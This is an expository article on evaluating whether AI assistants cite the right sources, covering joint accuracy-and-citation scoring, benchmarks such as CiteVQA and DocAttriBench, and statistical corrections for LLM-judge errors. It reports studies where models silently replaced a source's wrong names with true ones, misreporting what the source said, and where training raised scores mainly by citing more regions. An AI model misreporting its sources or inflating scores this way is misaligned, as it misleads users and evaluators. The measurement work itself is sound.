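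A careful accuracy test can catch some misattributions, but it records them as factual errors. In DeepFact-Bench, a single error fails the whole sentence, and the main score only separates supported sentences from unsupported ones. A sentence with the wrong author therefore counts the same as one with the wrong number. The researchers have an error category for real facts assigned to the wrong author, venue or year, so someone could separate misattributions from other errors by going back to the labels.

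Scoring the parts of a sentence separately doesn't isolate errors of attribution. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a complex claim into a main statement and qualifiers, such as a time or place, and makes each part worth one point. Its qualifier types include provenance, meaning where something comes from. If the source is a claim's only qualifier, a claim with the wrong source loses one point out of two instead of failing entirely, but the total doesn't show whether the lost point was for a wrong source or a wrong year.

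### Two assistants with the same accuracy

The search assistant in the invented example, here called assistant A, answered 170 of 200 questions accurately but gave a wrong source for 51 of those answers. Suppose assistant B also answers 170 accurately but gives a wrong source for only 17 of them.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| **Accuracy** | **85%** | **85%** |
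| Accurate answers with a wrong source | 51 | 17 |
| **Misattribution rate** | **30%** | **10%** |
| Joint score | 59.5% | 76.5% |

A and B score the same on an accuracy test, but someone who opened every link could confirm 153 of B's correct answers and only 119 of A's.

A small difference in accuracy between A and B makes the problem worse. If B had answered 168 questions correctly instead of 170, it would score 84%, and a ranking by accuracy would put A first. Developers who choose between versions of their own assistant by accuracy could likewise make the links much worse without noticing, as long as the answers stayed right.

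### When a model corrects its source

In these examples, the accuracy test doesn't check the source. Such a test can also reward a model for misreporting the source. Suppose a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model writes that the essay is about a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. That is true of Confucius, but it isn't what the student wrote, so the teacher doesn't learn of the student's mistake. A test that checks summaries against the facts would pass this one and fail one that reported the essay faithfully.

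Li and colleagues, who use this example, call the error "harmful factuality". It is an unusual kind of misattribution because the source is the right document but contradicts the true statement credited to it.

To measure it, they took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names of people, places and other things with wrong ones. For "hard" swaps, GPT-4o picked a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. For "soft" swaps, they added random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside BERT, a smaller language model, and took the closest word in its vocabulary. Eight models then summarized the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. A response counted as harmful factuality if it contained the original name and not the replacement.

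The table gives results for summaries. The published rates look low because models left out most of the altered names. The rates in brackets exclude those omissions, so they measure how often a model silently restored the true name when it mentioned either version.

| Model | Hard swaps | Soft swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% (12%) | 5.9% (33%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% (10%) | 5.4% (32%) |
| o1 | 1.9% (10%) | 3.9% (25%) |
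| o4-mini | 3.5% (14%) | 7.7% (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% (6%) | 4.8% (20%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5% (5%) | 1.9% (6%) |

The hard swaps are probably the better guide, because the soft method replaces even a name of several words with a single vocabulary item. Some of the results may have looked like accidental errors, which a good editor would also correct. GPT-4.1 still silently corrected about one in eight of the hard swaps it mentioned.

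The rate also depends on whether it includes names that appear more than once. For GPT-4o and hard swaps in the first quarter of a text, the rate was 4.4% of all altered names, but it fell to 1.7% when the researchers excluded repeated names.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of omitted names because the model must choose between the true name and the replacement used in the text. With hard swaps, GPT-4.1 chose the replacement in 64% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 83%. GPT-4.1 therefore chose the true name in up to 36% of cases.

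Li and colleagues conclude that larger models do this more, presumably because they know more. Their results only partly support this conclusion. GPT-4o did it more often than GPT-4o-mini, but o4-mini did it more often than the larger o1 in summaries and rephrased texts, though not in the multiple-choice questions. The three Llama models barely differed in their summaries of texts with hard swaps. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

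Telling models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge cut the rate for soft swaps by about half in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For a teacher, the best summary would probably keep the student's error and point it out. Such a summary would contain both names, which was rarer than a silent correction. With hard swaps, both names appeared in GPT-4.1's summaries for 1.4% of the altered names, and in some of those cases the model had confused the two.

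### The opposite gap in citation scores

Checking each statement against its cited source would catch the Confucius summary, because the essay doesn't support it. Rashkin and colleagues wrote the AIS standard for human judges to do this check. The ALCE benchmark of 2023 automated it, using a language model to decide whether the cited passages support a statement. Its two main citation measures are *citation recall*, the share of statements that their cited sources support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that contribute to that support. Precision is meant to catch padding, since adding useless citations to a good one lowers precision but not recall.

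Neither recall nor precision depends on whether the statement is true. In the example of 200 answers, each answer has one statement and one link, so both are 137 of 200, or 68.5%. The other 63 answers count as failures, even though 51 of them are true. ALCE also scores correctness, but as a separate average, so readers can't tell from the published figures how many failed citations belong to true statements.

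The 51 true answers need only a new link and the 12 false ones need a new answer, but a judge given only a claim and a source can't tell them apart. The output format of *SEVA*, the system for training such judges, includes a proposed correction. When a claim mentions 12 countries and the source mentions 8 nations, the judge proposes "Change 12 to 8." This is correct if the model misread its source. But if the study covered 12 countries and the model merely cited the wrong report, the change would make a true statement false.

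Citation recall can also stay the same when an assistant improves. Suppose assistant A's developers correct the 12 false answers but leave the links as they are, and the linked pages don't support the new answers either. Accuracy rises from 85% to 91%, while recall stays at 68.5%. The misattribution rate rises from 30% to 35%, because 63 of the 182 accurate answers now have a wrong source. Someone watching only the misattribution rate would think the assistant had got worse, although no link changed and 12 more answers are right.

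## Scoring the answer and the source together

In the example of 200 answers, total accuracy and total support did not settle how many accurate answers had a good source. In general, if *a* is the share of answers that are accurate and *s* the share whose cited page supports them, the two totals only confine the share that are accurate but unsupported, *u*, to a range:

a − min(a, s) ≤ u ≤ min(a, 1 − s)

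The share of answers that are accurate but unsupported is at its lower limit when as many accurate answers as possible have supporting pages, and at its upper limit when as many unsupported answers as possible are accurate.

In the example, *a* is 85% and *s* is 68.5%, so *u* can lie anywhere from 16.5% to 31.5%. The actual share is 25.5%.

The range is as wide as the smallest of four shares: accurate, false, supported and unsupported answers. Here the smallest is the false answers, at 15%, so the range is 15 points wide. If the assistant answered 98% of the questions correctly and its support stayed at 68.5%, the range would be only two points wide, running from 29.5% to 31.5%. Separate totals for accuracy and support are therefore nearly enough when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail one of the tests. Otherwise the evaluator has to record both verdicts for each answer.

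### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some citations are right by luck. Suppose a search returns k pages, exactly one of which supports the answer, and an assistant that can't tell which one it is picks at random. If the assistant knows the right page for a share g of its answers, the share with a good link will be

r = g + (1 − g) / k

Solving for g gives the corrected figure:

g = (r − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

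The assistant in the example had a good link for 119 of its 170 accurate answers, so r is 70%. That is a much better result when there are more candidate pages, because fewer of the good links are luck. With five candidates, g is (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 62.5%, and about 13 of the 119 good links were luck. With two candidates, g falls to 40%, and 51 of them were luck.

If several pages support the answer, the chance of picking a supporting page at random rises from 1/k to the share of pages that support it. Assistants also rarely pick at random. One that always cites the top search result might do much better than chance without reading any pages, so the score from that rule is often a better baseline than 1/k.

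The correction helps when comparing tests with different numbers of candidates. It should not replace the misattribution rate, because a correct link lets a reader confirm the answer just as well even if the model guessed the link. The correction makes little difference in a long document, since a model has hundreds of paragraphs, tables and figures to choose from.

### How CiteVQA gives both verdicts

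Ma and colleagues published CiteVQA in May 2026. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which average about 41 pages. Roughly half the questions come with a single document. The others come with several, and the evidence may be in one or more of them.

Language models did most of the work of building the test:

1. Software divided every page into elements, such as a whole paragraph, table or figure.
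2. A model collected elements that belonged together, and a model then wrote a question and answer about them, following templates taken from real questions.
3. Another model tried to answer from the collected evidence alone. If it failed, the question was no good and the researchers dropped it.
4. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, tried to answer without any document. The researchers also dropped every question it got right.
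5. Finally, they covered one element at a time and had a model answer again. If the answer was now wrong, the covered element became "crucial evidence". They kept only questions with at least one such element.

The fourth step removes only the questions that Qwen3-VL-235B can answer from memory, so a model with wider knowledge may still answer some of the remaining ones that way. The fifth step covers only elements within the collected evidence, but the same fact may appear elsewhere in the document, and a citation to that place would also be correct.

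The scoring rule allows for this. A model under test writes its answer and gives the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence. The response then gets three marks:

- *Answer*, from 0 to 5, for how well it matches the reference answer.
- *Relevance*, from 0 to 5, for how well the contents of the boxes support the answer.
- *Recall*, from 0 to 1, for the share of crucial elements that the boxes capture. A box captures an element if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. A box around a whole page therefore misses a paragraph that fills a fifth of it.

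A model acting as judge gives the first two marks, and software calculates the third. A response passes *Strict Attributed Accuracy*, here called the strict score, if

answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

If a question has one or two crucial elements, the recall route requires all of them. If it has three, two are enough. The relevance route accepts good evidence that the researchers did not mark as crucial.

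One question asks for the hourly rates of two roles in each of the five years for which a contract can be renewed. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and GPT-5.4 both listed all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead in the first year. Gemini cited the table of rates for the optional years. GPT-5.4 cited a different price table in the same contract, which gives $145 for the first year, so anyone who checked the citation would probably conclude that the correct rates were wrong. GPT-5.4 got 5 for its answer, 1 for relevance and 0 for recall, so it failed.

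### High answer scores with low strict scores

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table shows scores for six of them, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns give the share of the necessary pages that each model cited and the share of crucial elements that its boxes captured.

| Model | Answer score | Strict score | Right page | Right element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 | 66.0 |
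| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 | 31.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.4 gives the best answers but scores 17 points below Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview on the strict test. Qwen3.6-Plus answers almost as well as either of them, but it finds only half of the right pages and passes the strict test less than a fifth of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro nearly always finds the right page but then boxes the wrong part of it.

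GPT-5.4's strict score is almost twice its recall, which suggests that many of its passes came from relevance judgments. The strict score therefore depends heavily on the judge. On a sample of 200, the judge's average marks were close to those of human experts.

Subtracting the strict score from the answer score, which gives 28 points for GPT-5.4, does not give the model's misattribution rate, because the answer score is an average mark and not a share of correct answers. An average of 80 could mean that every answer got 4 out of 5, in which case all of them count as correct, or that four-fifths of the answers got full marks and the rest got nothing.

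If the judge gives only whole marks, the average scores still limit what the misattribution rates can be. GPT-5.4 could average 87.1 only if at least 68% of its answers scored 4 or 5, and all of them may have. Since 59% of its responses passed the strict test, its misattribution rate is between 13% and 41%. The same calculation gives at most 24% for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and between 73% and 83% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen3.6-Plus has the highest rate of the three, but the ranges for the other two overlap.

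Ma and colleagues' breakdown of the failed responses is a better guide. They sorted these failures into four groups: wrong answer, right answer with the wrong page, right page with the wrong element, and right element with an imprecise box. The wrong page and wrong element groups together made up 34.8% to 51.7% of failures, depending on the model. Most of the rest were wrong answers.

GPT-5.4 failed on 41% of the questions. If its failures fit the published range, it gave a correct answer with evidence from the wrong page or element on 14% to 21% of all questions, well below the 28 points estimated by subtraction. Even this range may slightly overstate misattribution, because the "wrong page" group includes responses with no box, which lack a citation rather than give a wrong one.

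### Does the test measure skill at drawing boxes?

A person can know which table contains a number and still be bad at giving its coordinates. If models have the same difficulty, a low strict score may be a poor indicator of whether they can identify the evidence.

Ma and colleagues answer this objection with the fourth group in their breakdown, imprecise boxes, which account for only 1% to 5% of failures. Even in the least favorable combination of the published figures, they make up at most about one in eight of the failures with a correct answer. The definition is also generous, since a box counts as imprecise rather than as the wrong element if at least half of the smaller of the two areas lies inside the larger.

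This is a good reply to the complaint that the boxes are too tight or too loose, but it doesn't deal with boxes that land in the wrong place. Suppose a model selects the correct table but gives coordinates too low on the page, so the box falls on the paragraph underneath. The breakdown records a wrong element, just as if the model had selected the paragraph. One of the paper's examples looks like this kind of error. Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but some of its boxes were blank or cut off part of the evidence. A model is unlikely to select a blank area as evidence, so it had probably misplaced the blank boxes.

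The resolution of the page images also affects the scores. With half as many pixels, Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its strict score fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Most open models received smaller images than the commercial ones because they can take in less data at once, so image size may explain part of the gap between the two groups. It can't explain the result of Qwen3.6-Plus, which received full-size pages.

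### Asking for quotes instead of coordinates

A more direct test keeps the model, questions and pages the same and changes only how the model has to point to its evidence. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, July 2026) tests six open models this way on 719 of CiteVQA's 987 single-document questions, leaving out those whose PDF was no longer available or did not match the recorded evidence.

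In one condition, the models gave coordinates as before. In the other, they copied out the words that supported their answer, and software located the quote in the document. The software divided each document into blocks, with a median of 388 per document. It then compared each quote with an image of every block and picked the best match, without using the same block twice. For a table or figure, the model could quote a cell, a caption or a note.

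Liu and colleagues also report the share of correct answers that fail the strict test, which CiteVQA leaves out. An answer counts as correct if its mark is at least 4. In the models' names, 8B, for example, means 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Correct answers with failed evidence: coordinates | Quotes | Strict score: coordinates | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 41.2% | 1.4 | 22.4 |
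| Qwen3-VL-30B | 92.1% | 47.0% | 3.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3% | 65.4% | 11.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 40.5% | 16.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.9% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.1% | 38.6% | 9.2 | 42.4 |

The failure rate fell by roughly half or more in five of the six models. The answers hardly changed, except that Qwen3-VL-8B's answer score dropped by 6.2 points, mainly on questions that needed arithmetic. For these open models, much of what CiteVQA counted as citing the wrong evidence was therefore a problem with coordinates. But with quotes, about 40% or more of the correct answers still failed.

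Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's strict score of 76.0 shows that models can learn to use coordinates. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) adds evidence that the way of pointing to a source matters. It ignores the citations a model writes and reads the source from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. In long documents, this located the evidence better than the written citations did.

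The rates in the table also include answers without a usable citation. With quotes, Qwen3.5-9B gave a usable citation in only 49.2% of its responses, although about 86% of its answers were correct. At least four in ten of its correct answers therefore lacked one, so its 65.4% rate is largely due to failure to cite in the required format. Qwen3-VL-30B had the same problem with coordinates. It gave a readable box in a third of its responses and often gave a page number or section title instead.

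These results also confirm the warning about average marks. With quotes, Qwen3-VL-8B had an answer score of 53.4, but its strict score and failure rate together imply that only 38% of its answers were correct. About 16% of all its responses were correct with bad evidence, whereas subtracting the strict score from the answer score would give 31%.

### Did the models know where the evidence was?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could already describe where the evidence was but could not give its coordinates. The result might instead be due to the software that finds the quotes, so they ran several controls and in each measured the share of necessary elements found.

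They first moved every coordinate box to the block it overlapped most on the same page, which fixes boxes that are slightly off. The models then found between 5% and 24% of the elements, up from at most 8%. With quotes, they found between 25% and 45%. So imprecise boxes were a bigger part of the problem than Ma and colleagues' breakdown suggests, but still the smaller part.

Next they gave the search software only the question. It found 23% to 29% of the elements, fewer than with quotes for every model, though the difference for Gemma-3-12B was under one percentage point. When they added the model's answer, the software found 33% to 43%, which was more than with quotes for three of the six models.

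The last result makes the conclusion less certain, because a search for "$170 technical lead" will find the right table even if the person typing it doesn't know where the table is. Liu and colleagues treat the answer as another piece of text in which the model reveals the location. The experiment proves that software can find much better evidence for these answers than the models' coordinates do, but not that the models knew where the evidence was. The quotes did add some information, since they led to elements that the question and answer together had missed.

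How the passage was found doesn't matter to a reader checking an answer. The method does carry a risk for that reader, because the software returns a block for every quote, so even a quote the model invented gets a plausible location.

### Training a model to quote better evidence

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to choose better quotes. Normally this would require people to mark the right region for thousands of questions. They avoided that by having another model judge the results. For each of 1,584 training questions, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote eight responses, and the software found the blocks for their quotes. The judge saw images of those blocks and gave three marks out of 5: one for the answer (A), one for the relevance of the evidence (R) and one for how completely it covered the answer (C). The training then favored responses with a higher reward:

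reward = (A / 5) × (R + C) / 10

The two parts are multiplied, so the total is zero if either the answer or the evidence scores zero. If an answer gets full marks and its evidence gets 4 for relevance and 2 for coverage, the total is 0.6.

With training, the strict score for quotes rose from 22.4 to 33.8, and the share of correct answers with failed evidence fell from 41.2% to 28.4%. Before training, the same model scored 1.4 with coordinates instead of quotes, so the change to quotes accounts for 21 points and the training for 11.

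However, the trained model cited 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1, and the share of its citations that matched marked evidence dropped from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers cut its citations back to the earlier number, it found no more of the necessary elements than before, so the gain came mostly from citing more.

The researchers also calculated a version of the strict score that ignores recall and requires a relevance mark of at least 4. It rose from 19.1 to 27.4, so the additional cited regions often did help to support the answer. But a reader has to look through twice as many regions, and the strict score doesn't penalize that. These results all come from one training run on one model.

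### DocAttriBench and what the totals hide

CiteVQA is too small to train on. *DocAttriBench*, from September 2026, has 295,554 questions with answers on 237,418 page images. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues took these from existing public datasets and used software to find the evidence.

Their method also covers one element of the page at a time, but it doesn't ask a model for a new answer. It measures how probable the model finds the reference answer with and without the element. The measure is *perplexity*, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability:

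score of an element = log(perplexity with the element covered) − log(perplexity of the full page)

The element with the highest score becomes the evidence. In most of the data, the researchers kept a question only if that score was at least 0.1 and exceeded the next best score by at least 0.1. A score of 0.1 means that covering the element raised perplexity by about a tenth. This filter removes questions whose answer appears in two places. It also removes many that need evidence from several places, which makes the test simpler than CiteVQA.

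To check the choices, they repeated the covering on 1,600 questions with a model that had not been used to build the dataset. Covering the chosen element made the answer less probable in 89% of cases. Covering a random area of the same size had a quarter of the effect on average.

De Grandis and colleagues score the answer and the box separately and together. A response gets the joint point only if its answer and its box each score above one half. The table shows their results on 4,857 questions about web pages. The F1 score falls if a model misses the right box or adds wrong ones.

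| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.9% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.2% | 56.7% | 36.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores higher than InternVL3-8B on answers and on boxes separately, but it gets both right on the same question less often. A reader who looked only at the first two columns would therefore pick the wrong model for tasks that need both.

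Based on the first two columns alone, the share of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses that are accurate but have the wrong box could be anywhere from 12% to 43%. With the third column, the share comes to about 32%. These numbers are approximate because the scores in the first two columns include partial credit and those in the third do not.

An evaluator without joint results might multiply the separate totals for correct answers and correct boxes, which assumes that a correct answer makes a correct box neither more nor less likely. For Qwen3-VL-32B, this gives 38.7%, which is fairly close to the real figure. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it gives 6.6%, more than twice the real figure. Partial credit may explain some of that difference, but the evaluator could not know in advance which models' estimates would be accurate.

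Having to answer and locate the evidence at the same time is only a small part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B the correct answer and asked only for the box around the evidence, its average F1 over seven test sets rose from about 40% to only 47%.

Training made a much larger difference. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on DocAttriBench, its average joint score rose from under 10% to 37%, compared with about 25% for the 32B model without that training. Its average answer accuracy fell slightly, from about 60% to 59%, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. The same method produced both the training data and the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning how that method chooses its boxes.

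### Results since CiteVQA

*AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports further results on 1,175 of the CiteVQA questions. These include results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Ma and colleagues had not tested, and GPT-5.1, which is older than GPT-5.4. Newer models have since overtaken those with strict scores above, so these scores may underestimate current systems.

The task was harder than the original test because the models first had to find the right pages in a large collection. Zhao and colleagues compared two setups. In the simpler one, a model reads ten retrieved pages together and answers. In the other, which they call AttriSwarm, a lead model splits up the question, separate copies each examine a single page, and the lead model combines their findings.

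| Model and arrangement | Answer accuracy | Overlap with the right region |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ten pages together | 53.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.1, AttriSwarm | 66.3% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pages together | 53.9% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, AttriSwarm | 62.5% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.1 improved on both measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more correct answers, but its boxes overlapped the right regions only about half as much as before. Choosing an arrangement for Claude by accuracy alone would therefore have made its citations worse.

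The paper also has a "joint" score, but it combines the choice of page with the overlap and leaves out the answer, so it doesn't show how many of Claude's correct answers pointed to the wrong region. The range at the start of this section doesn't show this either, because an average overlap of 8.1% is not a share of answers. Zhao and colleagues scored the answer and the region for every question, so they could calculate the number without running the models again.

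## Checking the judge that decides whether a source supports a claim

Like CiteVQA, most large studies of citations use a language model as judge, because people would take too long to read tens of thousands of cited pages. But people can read about a hundred, compare their verdicts with the judge's, and use the differences to correct the measured rate.

### How an automatic judge reaches a verdict

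Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a classifier from Oumi that estimates the probability that a text supports a sentence, in their audit of health answers in Google's AI Overviews. Many web pages are too long for HallOumi, so they split each page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens, or about 1,200 words. A sentence passed if its estimated probability of support was at least 0.5 for any window of any page cited for it. A statement, usually a paragraph or bullet point, passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.

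Both rules can produce errors. Suppose an answer gives George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the cited biography has his date of birth at the top and the release date much further down. No window contains both dates, so the classifier will probably reject a good source. But a bullet point with two sentences passes even if one of them has no support.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) instead prompted a general language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single claims and compare them with the text of the cited pages. The model gave each claim one of five labels: clear support, vague support, conflicting sources, contradiction or omission. For example, it labeled as a contradiction the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, because the cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

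The judge has to be asked only whether the source supports the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, six model judges disagreed on 263 decisions about whether a source was relevant, but on only 115 about whether it supported the claim. They disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim.

### How the judge's errors shift the rate

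A judge can reject a good source or accept a bad one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of good sources it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad sources it rejects. If θ is the true share of statements with a good source, the share p that the judge accepts is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the good sources the judge accepts, and the second is the bad ones it accepts. Rejecting good sources makes the misattribution rate look too high, and accepting bad ones makes it look too low.

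The two errors cancel out at only one value of the true rate, θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. This judge overstates an assistant's true rate when that rate is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%.

In the invented example of 200 answers, 119 of the 170 accurate answers had a good source and 51 did not. A judge with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 91% would accept about 91 of the good sources and 5 of the bad ones. The measured misattribution rate would be 44%, although the true rate is 30%.

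### Drawing a sample and labeling it blind

To find out how often a judge makes each error, an evaluator can follow five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the statements that the judge has already assessed.
2. Have at least two people label each one from the same source, without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how often they agree with each other and with the judge.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity, and use them to correct the rate.
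5. Report an interval that allows for the size of the labeled sample.

A random sample may contain very few of the rarer verdicts. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for checking claims in legal answers, avoided this by sampling 37 claims from each of the tool's four verdicts. Two law-trained annotators labeled the claims without seeing the verdicts and were not told about the quotas. Equal quotas require an adjustment afterward. If a judge accepts 90% of all claims but half of the sampled claims are ones it rejected, a sensitivity calculated directly from the sample will be too low.

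Two people will agree on some labels by chance, so researchers usually report *Cohen's kappa* as well as the raw percentage:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two annotators in *GANDR* agreed on 88.5% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.846. Kappa is 0 if annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. *GANDR* then tested the tool only on the 131 claims they agreed on. This leaves out the claims that people find hardest, and probably makes the tool look better than it is.

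The annotators also worked with claims the tool had already split up, so they could not notice facts it had dropped. Xu and colleagues tested the splitting step separately on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but 273 facts were missing, so about one fact in six never reached the verifier.

### Correcting the figure in the medical audit

Agnoli and colleagues had two people judge 100 statements from their audit.

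| | People: supported | People: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HallOumi: supported** | 51 | 3 | 54 |
| **HallOumi: not supported** | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The classifier and the people agreed on 81 of the 100 statements. They would agree on about 51 by chance, so kappa is 0.61. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the classifier rejected a source that a person had accepted. It accepted 51 of the 67 sources that people accepted, a sensitivity of 76.1%, and rejected 30 of the 33 that people rejected, a specificity of 90.9%.

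Solving the earlier equation for θ gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the full audit, HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score. The corrected rate is

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

Agnoli and colleagues give a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6% for the corrected rate, so we can't tell from the audit whether more or less than half of the cited statements have support. The interval for the uncorrected rate, 46.1% to 48.2%, is much narrower, but it doesn't account for the classifier's errors, and the corrected rate lies well outside it.

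Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 statements that people labeled. With the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the classifier's 12,175 verdicts account for less than 2% of it. Running the classifier on more overviews would hardly narrow the interval, but having people label 400 statements would roughly halve its width. A single label can matter in a sample this small. If the classifier had correctly rejected 29 of the 33 bad sources instead of 30, the corrected rate would be 54.7%.

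The labels may contain mistakes. One person judged 60 of the statements and the other judged the remaining 40, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. Some of the 16 "good" sources that HallOumi rejected may have been bad.

A different correction gives a higher figure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it:

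θ = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. For the medical audit, λ is about 0.59, and the corrected rate is 0.67 + 0.59 × (0.471 − 0.54), or about 63%. This method assumes that the 100 statements are typical of the whole audit. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the sample has an unusually high share of supported statements, as long as the classifier's error rates are the same in the sample and the full audit. HallOumi accepted 54% of the sample but only 47.1% overall, so the sample may well have been unusual, which favors the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 56.7%. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by six points, so either figure is best treated as rough.

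### Using one correction for two assistants

A judge's error rates can differ between assistants, so the same correction may not work for all of them. Suppose two assistants both have good sources for 70% of their statements, but the second paraphrases more, and the judge's sensitivity is 10 points lower for it. If the evaluator corrects both results with the HallOumi figures, which are right for the first, the second will appear about 10 points worse.

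Fiedler found large differences of this kind in a test of answers to biology questions, where the judges assessed correctness instead of citations. He measured each judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one and 0.67 for HallOumi in the medical audit. The judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistakes in the judge's estimated error rates. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models gave high confidence that the worse one was better.

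An evaluator comparing assistants should therefore label a sample from each. For the same reason, the HallOumi figures from the medical audit may not apply to Oumi's own analysis of AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues ran a compressed version of the classifier, and only on answers to health questions.

### How other studies checked their judges

Xu and colleagues had two annotators relabel 20 verdicts for each of their five labels. The annotators' kappa was 0.94, and after they resolved their disagreements, the verifier matched their labels on 98 of 100 verdicts. It was too lenient in both of the other cases. They may have found no overly strict verdicts partly because they checked each claim only against the references that the verifier had matched to it, so they could have missed a supporting passage elsewhere.

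Even rare lenient errors matter here, because the verifier accepted 89% of all claims. The two errors were among 40 verdicts of support, an error rate of 5%. If both claims were actually unsupported and the same rate held for all accepted claims, the share of unsupported claims would be about 15.5% instead of the published 11.0%. Two errors are too few for a reliable correction, but they show that 98% agreement doesn't guarantee that the published share is accurate.

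Three other studies from 2026 checked judges on different material: *Verifiable by Construction* on quotes that models give as evidence for medical claims, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* on long research answers, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* on AI search that uses more than text.

| Study | Agreement between judge and people | Direction of the disagreements |
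|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 81% | Judge stricter in 16 of 19 |
| Xu and colleagues | 98% | Judge more lenient in both |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 91% and 89%, for two annotators | Judge stricter in all |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 69% on whether a claim had full support | Judge more lenient in 85% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 80% to 95%, for three judges | GPT-5.2 strict, Grok 4.1 Fast lenient |

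Some judges are too strict and others too lenient, so nobody can tell whether a published rate is too high or too low without checking the particular judge used. Agreement figures don't show which way a judge errs. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge agreed with the first annotator on 91.4% of 70 cases, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators' disagreements went both ways and partly canceled out, whereas the judge was stricter every time it differed from either of them.

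Ma and colleagues checked the CiteVQA judge by comparing its average scores with those of human experts. The judge gave GPT-5.4's evidence an average of 3.08 out of 5 for relevance, and the experts gave it 2.92. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the averages were 4.12 and 4.03. There were no significant differences in a statistical test.

The judge's average mark can match the experts' even when they disagree about individual responses. If the judge gives two responses 5 and 1 and the experts give them 1 and 5, both average 3. The strict score depends on whether each mark is at least 4, so a better check would count how often the judge and the experts agree on whether a response reaches 4.

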